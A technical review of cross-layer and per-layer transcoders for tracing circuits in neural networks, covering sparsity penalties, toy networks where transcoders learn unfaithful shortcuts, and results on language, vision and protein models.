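A crosscoder usually reconstructs the residual stream, which shows what a network represents at several layers. A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) predicts each MLP's output, so researchers can replace the MLPs with it and trace circuits through its features. These are circuits in the CLT, and they describe the original network only if both take the same steps. Nobody knows the true circuits in a language model to compare these with, so some researchers have tested transcoders on tiny networks whose workings they know exactly.

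### One encoder and many decoders

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, give each layer of a CLT one encoder, plus a decoder for its own MLP output and for each later one. If $u_l$ is the MLP input at layer $l$ and $m_l$ is the MLP's real output, the CLT computes

$$z^{(l)} = \text{JumpReLU}\bigl(W_{\text{enc}}^{(l)}\, u_l\bigr), \qquad \hat{m}_l = \sum_{k=1}^{l} W_{\text{dec}}^{(k \to l)}\, z^{(k)} .$$

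In a ten-layer network, a cross-layer transcoder feature at layer 3 has one encoder direction and eight decoder directions, one for each layer from 3 to 10. A cross-layer transcoder for a network with $L$ layers needs $L(L+1)/2$ decoder matrices, or 666 for 36 layers. Per-layer transcoders (PLTs) for the same 36-layer network need only 36.

Training minimises

$$\sum_l \lVert m_l - \hat{m}_l \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_l \sum_i \tanh\bigl(c\, \lVert D_i^{(l)} \rVert\, z_i^{(l)}\bigr),$$

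where $D_i^{(l)}$ is the long vector made by joining all the decoder directions of feature $i$ end to end. The tanh function rises from 0 and levels off at 1, so an active feature can add at most $\lambda$ to the loss, and $c$ sets how quickly it gets there. All the layers have to train together, because the prediction for a late layer depends on features from every earlier one. An error at layer 10 can change what a feature at layer 3 learns.

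### Replacement models and attribution graphs

Replacing the MLPs with the CLT gives what Ameisen and colleagues call a replacement model, in which the attention blocks run as usual. Errors accumulate from layer to layer because each encoder reads a residual stream that the CLT's earlier predictions have already altered.

To study a single prompt, they build a local replacement model. It adds the CLT's error at each layer and token back in as a constant, and keeps the attention patterns and normalisation factors at their values from the original run. Its outputs then match the network's exactly. They would match even with a poor CLT, because the error terms supply whatever the features miss, so the match is no evidence that the features are right.

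With these parts fixed, a feature's input before its threshold is a plain sum of contributions from earlier features, the prompt's tokens and the error terms. On one token, and leaving attention aside, feature $s$ at layer $l$ contributes

$$z_s \sum_{k=l}^{l'-1} d_s^{(k)} \cdot e_t$$

to feature $t$ at a later layer $l'$, where $d_s^{(k)}$ is the direction that $s$ writes at layer $k$ and $e_t$ is the encoder direction of $t$. Suppose $s$ is at layer 2 with activation 2, $t$ is at layer 5, and the dot products for layers 2, 3 and 4 are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. The contribution is 2 × 0.9 = 1.8. A PLT feature writes at only one layer, so a PLT would need features at layers 2, 3 and 4 to have the same influence.

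An attribution graph shows these contributions for one prompt. Its nodes are the active features, the tokens, the error terms and the output logits, and each edge is one contribution. The error nodes have no incoming edges, so an explanation can't be traced back past them. Edges between token positions include contributions carried by attention, but the graph doesn't explain why the attention heads attended to those positions. Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so Ameisen and colleagues keep only the nodes and edges that most affect the output. This typically removes nine tenths of the nodes and a fifth of the explained behaviour.

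### Why list a feature only once

PLT graphs tend to contain many near-copies of the same feature. *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026), which describes an open-source library for training CLTs, attributes the large size of these graphs partly to similar features that recur at many layers. One possible cause of this repetition is cross-layer superposition, in which several layers jointly build one feature.

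Amplification is another reason layers write the same information repeatedly. In many networks, the residual stream's vectors get much longer with depth, and each block divides its input by that length before reading it. A contribution of length 1 is a tenth of a vector of length 10, but only a fortieth of a vector of length 40. Later layers must therefore write the information again to keep it readable, and a PLT needs a new feature each time.

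Ameisen and colleagues give an example in which an 18-layer language model completes "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:". The per-layer transcoder graph contained a path of length seven made entirely of Copenhagen features. In the cross-layer transcoder graph, these all collapsed into features at layer 1. The shorter path is easier to read and less likely to be broken by one dictionary missing the feature.

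They also point out a disadvantage of the CLT. In the PLT graph, the Copenhagen features activated a Denmark feature, and the two kinds of feature then strengthened each other over several layers. The CLT graph showed none of this. If the network does work that way, the CLT has left out part of the computation. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that a CLT has a different causal structure from the network, which makes the CLT's mechanisms more likely to differ from the network's.

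### A network with two known steps

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) tests whether a CLT recovers the steps of a small network built by hand. The network computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where each input is 1 for true or −1 for false. XOR is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true.

The network has two MLP layers and no attention. The four neurons in the first layer compute

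$$e = \text{ReLU}(a - b - 1), \quad f = \text{ReLU}(b - a - 1), \quad g = \text{ReLU}(c - d - 1), \quad h = \text{ReLU}(d - c - 1),$$

and the second layer has a single neuron,

$$i = \text{ReLU}(e + f + g + h - 1) .$$

Take the input a = 1, b = −1, c = −1, d = 1. The neuron $e$ gets 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 and is active, while $f$ gets −1 − 1 − 1 = −3 and stays at 0. In the other pair, $g$ gets −3 and stays at 0, and $h$ gets 1. The second layer then computes 1 + 0 + 0 + 1 − 1 = 1, so the expression is true. If only one XOR is true, the sum is 1 − 1 = 0:

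| a, b, c, d | e | f | g | h | i |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, −1, −1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, −1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 1, −1, −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each of the nine values has its own dimension in the residual stream, so there is no superposition. The true circuit has two steps, in which the inputs determine $e$ through $h$, and these then determine $i$.

The researchers ran all 16 possible inputs and trained a JumpReLU CLT and PLTs on the MLP inputs and outputs, with 32 features per layer in the CLT. Both types reconstructed the outputs perfectly. The PLT for the second layer had a feature that was active only when the whole expression was true. The feature's encoder weights were nonzero only for $e$, $f$, $g$ and $h$, even though $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$ are still in the residual stream at that point, so the PLT had recovered the second step.

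With enough pressure towards sparsity, the CLT activated no second-layer features. Its first-layer features wrote $i$ directly through their decoders for the second layer. In the version the researchers examined closely, only eight first-layer features were ever active. Four corresponded to the four inputs that make the expression true. The other four each detected that one of the XORs was false and cancelled the values that would otherwise have been written. Each true input activated one feature, and each of the other inputs activated two or three.

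These eight features work as a lookup table. Someone who saw only the CLT's circuit would conclude that the inputs determine $e$ to $h$ and separately determine $i$. But the network never computes $i$ directly from the inputs. In the researchers' terms, the circuit is unfaithful because its features don't match the intermediate steps that removing parts of the network would reveal.

Ameisen and colleagues had hoped that varied training data and the requirement to reconstruct every layer's output would keep a CLT close to the network's mechanism. The toy CLT reconstructed every layer's output perfectly but still skipped a step in that mechanism.

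### Why the shortcut costs less

The researchers blame the sparsity penalty, which rises very little when a feature gains extra decoders. Lindsey and colleagues' crosscoder loss adds up the lengths of a feature's decoder directions, but the CLT penalty uses the length of the single vector formed by joining them. For a feature with activation 1 that writes a vector of length 1 at each of $N$ layers, that length is $\sqrt{1^2 + \dots + 1^2} = \sqrt{N}$. The penalty for writing to 16 layers is therefore 4, whereas adding up the lengths would give 16, the same as for 16 features that each write to one layer.

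The toy network shows how this plays out. On the input traced above, its first layer writes 1 to both $e$ and $h$, and its second layer writes 1 to $i$. Here are three ways to reproduce that with features of activation 1, ignoring the tanh. (The researchers standardised the outputs before training, so the actual costs were different.)

| Features used | Cost with joined length | Cost with separate lengths | Active features |
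|---|---|---|---|
| one each for e, h and i, as in the network | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| a first-layer feature for e and h, a second-layer feature for i | 2.41 | 2.41 | 2 |
| one first-layer feature for e, h and i | 1.73 | 2.41 | 1 |

With the joined length, the penalty is lowest for a single first-layer feature that writes everything. With separate lengths, the penalty is the same whether the transcoder uses that feature or a second-layer feature for $i$, so it still doesn't favor the network's own second step. Merging $e$ and $h$ into one feature also lowers the penalty, whichever length is used. This reduction comes from within a single layer, so it is available to a PLT too.

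A TopK dictionary limits the number of active features but does not penalize length, so once a feature is active, using more of its decoders adds no penalty. How strongly training favors skipping a layer then depends on how the limit works. If each layer has its own limit, leaving the second layer's features inactive makes no room for features elsewhere. If all layers share one limit, replacing three features with one makes room for two others.

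*Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sets one limit on the number of active features across all layers. It concatenates each feature's decoder vectors, multiplies the length of the result by the feature's activation, and keeps the features with the highest scores. Extra decoders therefore help a feature to be selected. For example, a feature with activation 1 that writes a vector of length 1 at each of 16 layers scores 4, the same as a single-layer feature with activation 4 and a decoder of length 1.

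Zhuo and colleagues trained such a CLT on Qwen3-8B with an average of 10 active features per layer. Layer 3 averaged 13.8, although the early layers are easy to reconstruct. They consider this consistent with the idea that early features can write to later layers at little extra penalty. But the average peaked at 14.4 in layer 16, where reconstruction is hard, and fell below 1 only in the last layer. The incentive to use early features emptied every later layer in the toy network, but it doesn't have to do so in other models.

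### Possible remedies

The researchers think separate decoder lengths are the most promising remedy to try next, but they had not trained a CLT that way. In an informal trial on CLTs for Qwen 3, the change had little effect on how active features were distributed across layers.

The tanh may explain why. Suppose $c$ is 1 and a feature with activation 1 writes a vector of length 1 at each of 16 layers. These are the costs in units of $\lambda$:

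| Penalty | One feature writing to 16 layers | 16 features writing to one layer each |
|---|---|---|
| tanh of the joined length | tanh 4 = 0.999 | 16 × tanh 1 = 12.2 |
| tanh of the summed lengths | tanh 16 = 1.000 | 12.2 |
| sum of a separate tanh for each layer | 16 × tanh 1 = 12.2 | 12.2 |

Adding the lengths inside the tanh hardly changes the penalty, because the function has already levelled off. One wide feature would get the same penalty as 16 narrow ones only if each layer had its own tanh. With smaller activations or a smaller $c$, the function is closer to a straight line, so adding the lengths inside it would have more effect.

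Another proposal is to let each feature write only to nearby layers. In an 80-layer network, a limit of five layers would reduce the number of decoder matrices from 3,240 to about 400, so training would also take much less compute. The limit could prevent the longest shortcuts, but it wouldn't fix the toy network, where the skipped step is in the next layer. A feature that persists through the whole network would also appear several times again. Lindsey and colleagues found that crosscoders kept improving as their windows widened, which suggests that many features extend that far.

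The researchers also suggest penalising large differences between layers in the number of active features, though this could cause a CLT to learn spurious features for a layer that does little. Another idea is to reward features whose activations follow those of neurons at the same layer. This would favour the network's own intermediate values, but it might also discourage features that no single neuron represents, and finding those is a large part of the reason for using dictionaries.

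### Does the shortcut matter?

The toy network has 16 possible input combinations and the CLT has 32 features per layer, which is enough for a complete lookup table. Twenty binary inputs would give over a million combinations, and memorising them would take far more features than computing the answer in steps. The researchers accept that such shortcuts may be impossible in larger settings. However, a CLT for a language model doesn't have to memorise every possible text, since a shortcut for a common phrase can be useful enough to justify the features it uses. The researchers also report signs of a bias towards early layers in GPT-2 and Gemma 2, though without a known circuit to confirm it.

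Another objection is that the function doesn't need two layers. One layer of four neurons can compute it:

$$i = \sum_{\pm,\,\pm} \text{ReLU}\bigl(\pm(a - b) \pm (d - c) - 3\bigr),$$

where the sum runs over the four combinations of signs. On the traced input, the neuron with two plus signs gets 2 + 2 − 3 = 1 and the other three stay at 0. If a one-layer solution is correct, why object to a CLT that finds one? The researchers reply that a CLT is supposed to show how the network solved the task, and this network used two steps. A correct answer by another route doesn't do that.

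The researchers tested the CLT only on the 16 inputs it was trained on, so they didn't show that its unfaithful circuit makes wrong predictions about new inputs. A sceptic might say that unfaithfulness matters only if it leads to such errors. The four-neuron formula shows how they could arise. For any inputs between −1 and 1, including fractions, it gives exactly the same $i$ as the two-layer network, but outside that range the two can differ. With a = 2, b = −1 and c = d = 0, the network computes $e$ = 2 and $i$ = 1, but the formula gives $i$ = 0. The trained CLT had different features from the formula, so it might diverge from the network on smaller inputs.

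The researchers regard faithfulness as a stronger requirement than correct behaviour on new inputs, because two different procedures can agree on all of them. For example, repeated addition and the multiplication method taught in schools always give the same answers. But the two accounts of the toy network predict different results for interventions, even on familiar inputs. Setting $e$ to zero after the first layer on the traced input makes the network's second layer compute $i$ as 0 + 0 + 0 + 1 − 1 = 0. The lookup table predicts that $i$ will still be 1, because it computes $i$ from $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$. The steps therefore matter in practice to anyone who wants to use a circuit to predict the effect of changing a network.

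### Breaking the handoff between layers

When a CLT feature writes to two layers, the layers may be building one feature together, or the second may be using an intermediate result from the first. Removing a neuron in the second layer can't distinguish these cases, because it could degrade the output in both. The researchers instead propose having the second layer compute its output without access to what the first layer wrote, while keeping the first layer's contribution in the residual stream for everything that follows.

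In the toy network, the second layer would then receive zeros for $e$ to $h$ and compute ReLU(−1) = 0 on every input. The network would never evaluate the expression as true, so it must be using two steps.

In a larger network the result could be less clear-cut. In this table of invented numbers, two layers together write 1.0 along some output direction:

| Mechanism | First layer writes | Second layer writes | Second layer writes after the break | Total after the break |
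|---|---|---|---|---|
| the layers build one feature from the same earlier information | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| the second layer amplifies what the first wrote | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.6 |
| the second layer transforms an intermediate feature | 0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |

Amplification is awkward because the second layer depends on the first, yet merging such layers is one of the purposes of a CLT. Comparing the directions the two layers write can help. The researchers treat nearly perpendicular directions as unambiguous evidence of a separate intermediate feature, but that seems too strong for real networks. Lindsey and colleagues' crosscoder results suggest that MLPs often pass on a feature in a new direction, so a perpendicular direction could still carry the same information. Checking whether the two directions are active on the same tokens would help.

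The test is also harder to do in a language model. In the toy network, the intermediate values have their own dimensions, so a researcher can remove them and nothing else. In a language model, the researcher first has to find the direction of the suspected intermediate feature, probably with another dictionary, and that dictionary may have missed it. Hiding the first MLP's whole output would avoid that search, but it would also hide a lot of unrelated information, so the second layer might fail for reasons unrelated to the feature.

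### Single-layer transcoders can be wrong too

The PLT recovered the right circuit in the Boolean network, so it is tempting to treat PLTs as the standard against which to check CLTs. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, shows why that isn't safe. His network has one layer and computes the absolute value of each entry of its input, using two neurons per entry:

$$y_j = \text{ReLU}(x_j) + \text{ReLU}(-x_j) .$$

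Each entry of a training input was usually either zero or a random number between −1 and 1. A transcoder trained on such data learned almost exactly the network's own neurons.

Olah then made one particular input appear repeatedly, the vector $p$ with 1 in its first three entries and 0 everywhere else. When $p$ made up 5% of the data, the transcoder learned a new feature that detected $p$ and wrote $p$:

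$$p \cdot \text{ReLU}(\alpha\, p \cdot x - b),$$

where $\alpha$ and $b$ are constants. The features for the first three entries also changed, so that they were no longer active on $p$. The network treats $p$ like any other input, so the transcoder had memorised something that the network had not.

Handling $p$ with the network's own neurons takes three active features, while the memorised version takes one. The same saving favours merging $e$ and $h$ in the Boolean network. Olah found that such a feature requires both repeated data and a penalty on activity, and that their product determines whether it forms. Internet text contains many repeated passages, such as software licences, so transcoders trained on language models probably see enough repetition. The language model may well have memorised some of these passages itself, and a feature for one it had memorised would be correct.

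The memorised feature and the network respond differently to a small change in the input. Suppose $\alpha$ is 1 and $b$ is 2, so that the memorised feature reproduces $p$ exactly. If the first entry falls from 1 to 0.7, the network's first three outputs are 0.7, 1 and 1. The memorised feature's activation is 0.7 + 1 + 1 − 2 = 0.7, so it writes 0.7 to all three.

The Jacobian, the matrix of how much each output changes with each input, captures this difference. Near $p$, and for the first three entries, the two Jacobians are

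$$J_{\text{network}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad J_{\text{memorised}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} .$$

Olah therefore added the squared difference between the network's Jacobian and the transcoder's to the training loss. Calculating both matrices in full would take too much compute for a real MLP, but comparing their effects on random vectors gives the same penalty on average. In the toy model, the penalty removed the memorised feature, but the features for the first three entries remained slightly distorted.

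Matching Jacobians has its own problems. A transcoder can add features with large weights and very negative biases. These features are barely active, so they incur little penalty, but they still change the Jacobian. Olah also doubts that a perfect match would be desirable in a network with superposition. If a feature is spread over ten neurons that also serve other features, the network's Jacobian contains small effects from that sharing, and a transcoder that copied them would be harder to understand. He asks readers to treat all of this as preliminary and low-confidence.

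However, a PLT has fewer ways to go wrong than a CLT. Each PLT has to predict one MLP's output from that MLP's real input, so it can misrepresent what happens within the layer but can't skip the layer. Olah compares this to requiring two sorting programs to have the same memory contents after every step, which probably forces them to be the same program. A CLT can predict a late layer's output from features it read many layers earlier, so much of that constraint doesn't apply to it. When a PLT has an intermediate feature that a CLT lacks, the CLT may have skipped a real step, or the PLT may have memorised a pattern in its training data.

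## Circuits from cross-layer and per-layer transcoders on real networks

In the hand-built Boolean network, the per-layer transcoders (PLTs) recovered both steps of the circuit, while the cross-layer transcoder (CLT) skipped one. For a trained language model, there is no known circuit to compare against, but researchers can still measure how much of a prediction each type of transcoder accounts for and check whether the two types lead to the same explanation of it.

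### Replacement and completeness scores

In an attribution graph, features don't explain influence that starts at an error node. Ameisen and colleagues use two scores to measure how much of a graph is free of such influence, and Zhuo and colleagues give the exact formulas for these scores.

Let $A_{v,u}$ be the weight of the edge from node $u$ to node $v$. The calculation first drops the signs and scales each node's inputs so that they add up to 1. It then adds up the paths of every length:

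$$\hat{A}_{v,u} = \frac{|A_{v,u}|}{\sum_{u'} |A_{v,u'}|}, \qquad B = \hat{A} + \hat{A}^2 + \hat{A}^3 + \cdots = (I - \hat{A})^{-1} - I .$$

The strength of a path is the product of its edges, and $B_{v,u}$ is the total strength of all paths from $u$ to $v$. If $t$ is the output logit, $E$ the prompt's tokens and $F$ the active features, the scores are

$$\text{replacement} = \sum_{e \in E} B_{t,e}, \qquad \text{completeness} = \frac{\sum_v B_{t,v}\, f_v}{\sum_v B_{t,v}}, \qquad f_v = \sum_{u \in E \cup F} \hat{A}_{v,u} .$$

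The sums over $v$ cover the features and the logit, which has a weight of 1. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that can be traced back to the prompt without passing through an error node. The completeness score is the average share of each node's direct input that comes from tokens or features, weighted by the node's influence on the output.

Here is an invented graph with two features, where each row shows the sources of one node's input:

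| Node | Tokens | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Error nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | 0.9 | – | – | 0.1 |
| Feature 2 | 0 | 0.6 | – | 0.4 |
| Output | 0 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

Feature 2 has an influence of 0.5 on the output. Feature 1 has an influence of 0.3 directly and 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 through feature 2, for a total of 0.6. Nine tenths of feature 1's input comes from tokens, so the replacement score is 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54. The completeness score is (1 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6) / (1 + 0.6 + 0.5), or 0.78. It is higher because it still counts a node's other inputs when one is poor.

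Neither score measures how well the graph matches the steps the network takes. Both types of transcoder reconstructed the Boolean network's outputs perfectly, so the error nodes would contribute nothing and both scores would be 1 for the right circuit and for the wrong one.

The scores also depend on how many features are active. Zhuo and colleagues averaged them over 100 prompts for four CLTs of Qwen3-8B that enforced sparsity in different ways. The replacement scores ranged from 0.577 to 0.617. The JumpReLU version had the worst reconstruction but the second-highest replacement score. The researchers attribute that score to its 452 active features per token, compared with 360 or fewer in the others.

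### Anthropic's comparison

Ameisen and colleagues trained both types on an 18-layer language model. Moving from PLTs to CLTs improved the average scores more than any other change of method, and larger dictionaries brought further but diminishing gains. To show what the difference looks like in practice, they give figures for individual graphs from dictionaries of 10 million features:

| | CLT | PLT |
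|---|---|---|
| Completeness score | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Replacement score | 0.61 | 0.37 |
| Average path length from prompt to output | 2.3 | 3.7 |

The two scores are for graphs of one prompt and the path lengths are for graphs of another, so none of these figures is an average over many texts.

The CLT and the PLTs have almost the same completeness scores but very different replacement scores. Path length could explain most of the gap in replacement scores. If a share $q$ of every node's input is free of error, about $q^n$ of the influence along a path of $n$ steps avoids the error nodes. That gives $0.80^{2.3}$, or 0.60, for the CLT and $0.78^{3.7}$, or 0.40, for the PLTs, which are close to the reported scores. The estimate is rough because it combines two prompts, but it suggests that the CLT explains each step about as well as the PLTs do and scores higher because its paths have fewer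 steps. The shorter paths are a real advantage if the missing steps only repeated a feature, as in the chain of Copenhagen features. If the network computed something in those steps, the CLT scores higher partly because it leaves that computation out.

Ameisen and colleagues also ran the replacement model without correcting its errors and checked whether its most likely next token matched the network's. The test was fairly demanding because they kept only prompts that the network answered correctly with less than 80% confidence. Their largest CLT matched on half of these prompts, and CLTs did better than PLTs with the same total number of features. But a CLT has more decoder weights per feature, about nine times as many in an 18-layer network. With equal training compute, they found CLTs better on some measures and about the same on others.

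Another experiment comes closer to comparing mechanisms. The researchers changed a feature at an early layer in both the network and the local replacement model, held attention patterns fixed, and compared the effects at each later layer. One layer later, the effects in the CLT's replacement model had a cosine similarity of roughly 0.8 with those in the network. The discrepancies grew considerably over the following layers, and larger dictionaries were slightly less faithful. Neither CLTs nor PLTs were clearly more faithful on this test. PLTs had broadly similar cosine similarities, and their squared error was lower than the CLT's after one layer, but in the largest PLTs it grew slightly faster after that.

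CLT graphs often correctly predict which features affect which others in the network, at least within a few layers. Over 20 prompts, the rank correlation between one feature's influence on another in the graph and the effect on the second feature of removing the first from the network was 0.72.

### Results from image and protein networks

In *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?*, Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues (2026) trained CLTs on two versions of CLIP, a network that matches images with text. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and treats each patch as a token. Both versions also have a summary token, whose final vector represents the whole image. The reconstructed MLP outputs had average cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97 with the real ones.

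Replacing the MLPs with the CLT preserved classification accuracy best when the researchers replaced only later layers or only the summary token's MLP outputs. In some cases accuracy improved, which counts slightly against faithfulness, because a faithful replacement would repeat the network's mistakes.

To see which layers' features the CLT was using, Chatzoudis and colleagues computed a share for each source layer. If $c_{i \to j}$ is what the features read at layer $i$ contribute to the reconstruction $\hat{y}_j$ at layer $j$, the share is

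$$\frac{c_{i \to j} \cdot \hat{y}_j}{\lVert \hat{y}_j \rVert^2},$$

averaged over tokens and images. For example, if two layers contribute (3, 0) and (1, 2), the reconstruction is (4, 2) and the shares are 12/20 and 8/20, or 60% and 40%. A layer that works against the total has a negative share.

For image patches, each layer's MLP output came mostly from features read at that same layer, so the CLT behaved much like a set of PLTs. For the summary token, it came from features read at many earlier layers. A CLT therefore doesn't always rely on its earliest features. The way the researchers enforced sparsity may have contributed to this result, since two of their three methods keep a fixed 128 features active at every layer, so the CLT gains no sparsity by leaving later layers inactive.

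Tsui, Talreja and colleagues (2026) compared the two types directly in *Protein Circuit Tracing via Cross-layer Transcoders*. They used ESM2-8M, a small six-layer network that learns from amino acid sequences much as a language model learns from text. They trained a CLT and PLTs with the same settings and the same number of active features at each layer, then replaced the MLPs with the transcoders and kept the attention outputs at their original values.

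They used two tasks, recognising protein families and predicting how mutations affect a protein's function. For each task, they trained a classifier or predictor on the network's final MLP output and tested whether it still worked on the reconstruction. They also looked for small circuits by adding the most influential features in batches until the circuit recovered 70% of the network's performance or matched the full transcoder's performance.

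| Task and measure | Network | CLT | PLT | CLT circuit | PLT circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protein family (F1) | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.49 |
| Effect of mutations (rank correlation) | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.35 |

The cross-layer transcoder (CLT) circuits used less than 1% of the available features. The advantage is large on protein families but only 0.03 on mutations, and results varied widely across the 12 experimental datasets.

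However, a CLT has its greatest advantage at the final MLP output. A PLT must rebuild that output from the features active at the last layer, while a CLT can use the active features of all six layers. With equal sparsity at each layer, the CLT could therefore use up to six times as many active features to rebuild the output that Tsui and colleagues measured. A PLT with six times as many active features at the last layer would be a useful comparison. Features that skip intermediate steps could also raise the CLT's score, because the tests depend only on the final output.

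Tsui and colleagues also used the circuits to design new protein variants, by raising the activations of selected features. The CLT's variants had higher predicted fitness than the PLT's in 71% of comparisons, according to a separate neural network they had trained on experimental data. They generated these designs from the same final reconstruction, so the CLT had the same advantage. *Circuit Tracing in Autoregressive Protein Language Models* also reports that CLTs substantially outperform local transcoders in ProGen3, a network that generates protein sequences.

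### Do CLT features gather in early layers?

The paper with the Boolean network, *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, also provides the main evidence against CLTs on language models, though it describes this part as "preliminary". If extra decoders add little to the sparsity penalty, a CLT should use early features in place of later ones, so its active features should be concentrated in the early layers.

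The researchers trained a JumpReLU CLT and PLTs on GPT-2 small, using 100 million tokens of web text and 10,000 features per layer. They set the sparsity so that about 12 to 15 features per layer were active on average. They trained the PLTs jointly on the sum of all layers' losses, so joint training alone could not explain a difference between the CLT and the PLTs. The PLTs had similar numbers of active features in every layer, while layer 0 of the CLT often had more than three times as many as later layers, and its last layers had especially few.

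This fits the prediction, but a CLT that skips nothing could produce the same pattern. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) restates the usual argument for CLTs, which is that a PLT tends to rediscover one feature at layer after layer. Suppose that six features arise at layer 0 and every later layer amplifies them, while each later layer also adds two short-lived features of its own. Ideal dictionaries would have these numbers of active features:

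| Layer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PLT | 6 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| CLT | 6 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The cross-layer transcoder has three times as many active features at layer 0 as at any other layer, while the per-layer transcoder's active features are spread nearly evenly across layers, although both describe the network correctly. An uneven distribution is evidence of skipped steps only if the early features also replace features that the network computes later, which can't be determined from the counts alone.

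The concentration in early layers also doesn't occur in every CLT. Zhuo and colleagues' JumpReLU CLT for Qwen3-8B had between 1.35 and 28.49 active features per layer, with the peak at layer 16 of 36. Its penalty depended only on the number of active features, not on decoder length, so writing to more layers didn't increase it. Even so, active features were concentrated in the layers whose MLP outputs were hardest to reconstruct, not in the early layers. The network, the penalty and the training data all differed from those in the GPT-2 experiment, so we can't tell which caused the different result.

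For Gemma 2 2B, the researchers compared contributions in attribution graphs instead of numbers of features. If $E_l$ is the set of positive edges that leave features at layer $l$, and $w_e$ is the weight of an edge, they calculated

$$C(n) = \frac{\sum_{l \le n} \sum_{e \in E_l} w_e}{\sum_{l} \sum_{e \in E_l} w_e},$$

the share of the total contribution that comes from layers 0 to $n$. The prompts were an equal mixture of memorised passages, hand-written prompts and ordinary text from the internet. (The write-up gives their number as 60 in one place and 45 in another.) With PLTs, the share rose roughly in a straight line through the network. With the CLT, it jumped at layer 1, and almost the whole contribution came from layers 0 and 1.

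Part of this difference comes from how contributions are counted. An edge from a CLT feature includes everything the feature writes at every layer, so a feature read at layer 1 that writes mainly at layer 20 counts as a contribution from layer 1. Persistent features would therefore shift the CLT's total towards the early layers even if the CLT skipped no step. But persistence can hardly explain why layers 2 to 25 contribute almost nothing, because nearly every feature that affects the output would have to exist by layer 1, before most of the attention blocks have run.

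Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski made the Gemma CLT, while the PLTs were the Gemma Scope transcoders, so the two types of dictionary may also differ in training text, sparsity and optimisation. The GPT-2 comparison controls for these differences but counts only active features. Training matched dictionaries on Gemma, with several random seeds for each type, would show how much of the jump at layer 1 is due to the cross-layer design.

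### How much do CLT features write to later layers?

A CLT can only skip steps if its features write to layers beyond their own. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* measures how much they do this in two open-source CLTs, one for Gemma 2 2B and one for Llama 3.2 1B. For a feature read at layer $l$, with decoder direction $d^{(k)}$ at layer $k$, the measure is

$$\frac{\sum_{k > l} \lVert d^{(k)} \rVert^2}{\sum_{k \ge l} \lVert d^{(k)} \rVert^2},$$

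the share of its squared decoder length that lies in later layers. A feature that writes only at its own layer has a share of 0.

For most features the share was above 0.8. The exceptions were mainly features whose encoder direction closely matched a single neuron in the layer they read from. In late layers, these features formed a separate group with a share of about 0.5. At every layer the researchers examined, features that resembled a neuron more closely wrote less to later layers, with correlations between −0.59 and −0.93.

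A share above 0.8 shows that a feature writes widely, but not that it avoids its own layer. A feature read at layer 18 of Gemma 2 2B can write to eight layers, 18 to 25. If it wrote equally long vectors to all of them, its share would be 7/8, or 0.875. At layer 0, the same calculation gives 25/26, or 0.96. The share also depends only on the vectors' lengths, so it doesn't show whether they point in the same direction, as amplification would suggest, or in different ones.

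The researchers suspect from this result that the cross-layer connections are unfaithful, because in per-layer transcoders the neuron-like features accounted for nearly all the match with the MLP's response to small changes, but they call the investigation preliminary. Cross-layer superposition would produce the same correlation. If several layers build a feature together, it should write to several layers, and there is no reason for it to match any single neuron in the first of them. Breaking the handoff between layers, as in the test proposed for the Boolean network, could help decide between the two explanations.

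### Predicting "sell" in the MIT licence

The MIT licence, a short text included with much open-source software, gives permission to "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or sell" copies. Given the text up to "and/or", Gemma 2 2B predicts "sell" with almost 100% probability. The model has memorised the passage, but it could still be using general knowledge of grammar to help produce the word. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* traces this prediction once with Gemma Scope's PLTs and once with Hanna and Piotrowski's CLT.

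In the PLT graph, two groups of late-layer features at the word "or" combine to produce the answer. One group promotes any form of the answer word, including "sold", "selling" and "sale". The other group is active in lists of present-tense verbs and selects the form of the answer by promoting present-tense verbs in general, such as "edit", "install" and "bake".

| | PLT graph | CLT graph |
|---|---|---|
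| Features that promote forms of "sell" | present | present |
| Features for lists of present-tense verbs | present in late layers | no counterpart found |
| Main inputs to the "sell" features | features for "and/or" and for software licences, plus some of the licence's own words | features at layers 0 and 1 that respond to particular tokens or are active almost everywhere |
| Explanation it suggests | general language circuits, with a correction for the memorised text | a lookup from the words of the licence |

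The CLT also had a feature that was active at exactly the commas in this list of verbs, but it too connected mainly to the first two layers.

The researchers then tested whether the verb features are general. They had a language model write 20 prompts with lists of present-tense verbs and 20 control prompts. The features were active at the expected positions in 11 of the 20 lists and in none of the controls, so they are selective but miss nearly half of the relevant cases. Twenty controls are also too few to rule out some false alarms, since a feature active on 14% of such texts would be inactive on all 20 about 5% of the time.

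To test causality, they steered two of the verb features, one at layer 22 and one at layer 25, with a strength of −0.7. The network then predicted "selling" instead of "sell". They repeated the test on a licence they had made up that also listed present-tense verbs. The same features were active there, and steering them shifted the prediction towards words such as "publishing", "printing" and "licensing".

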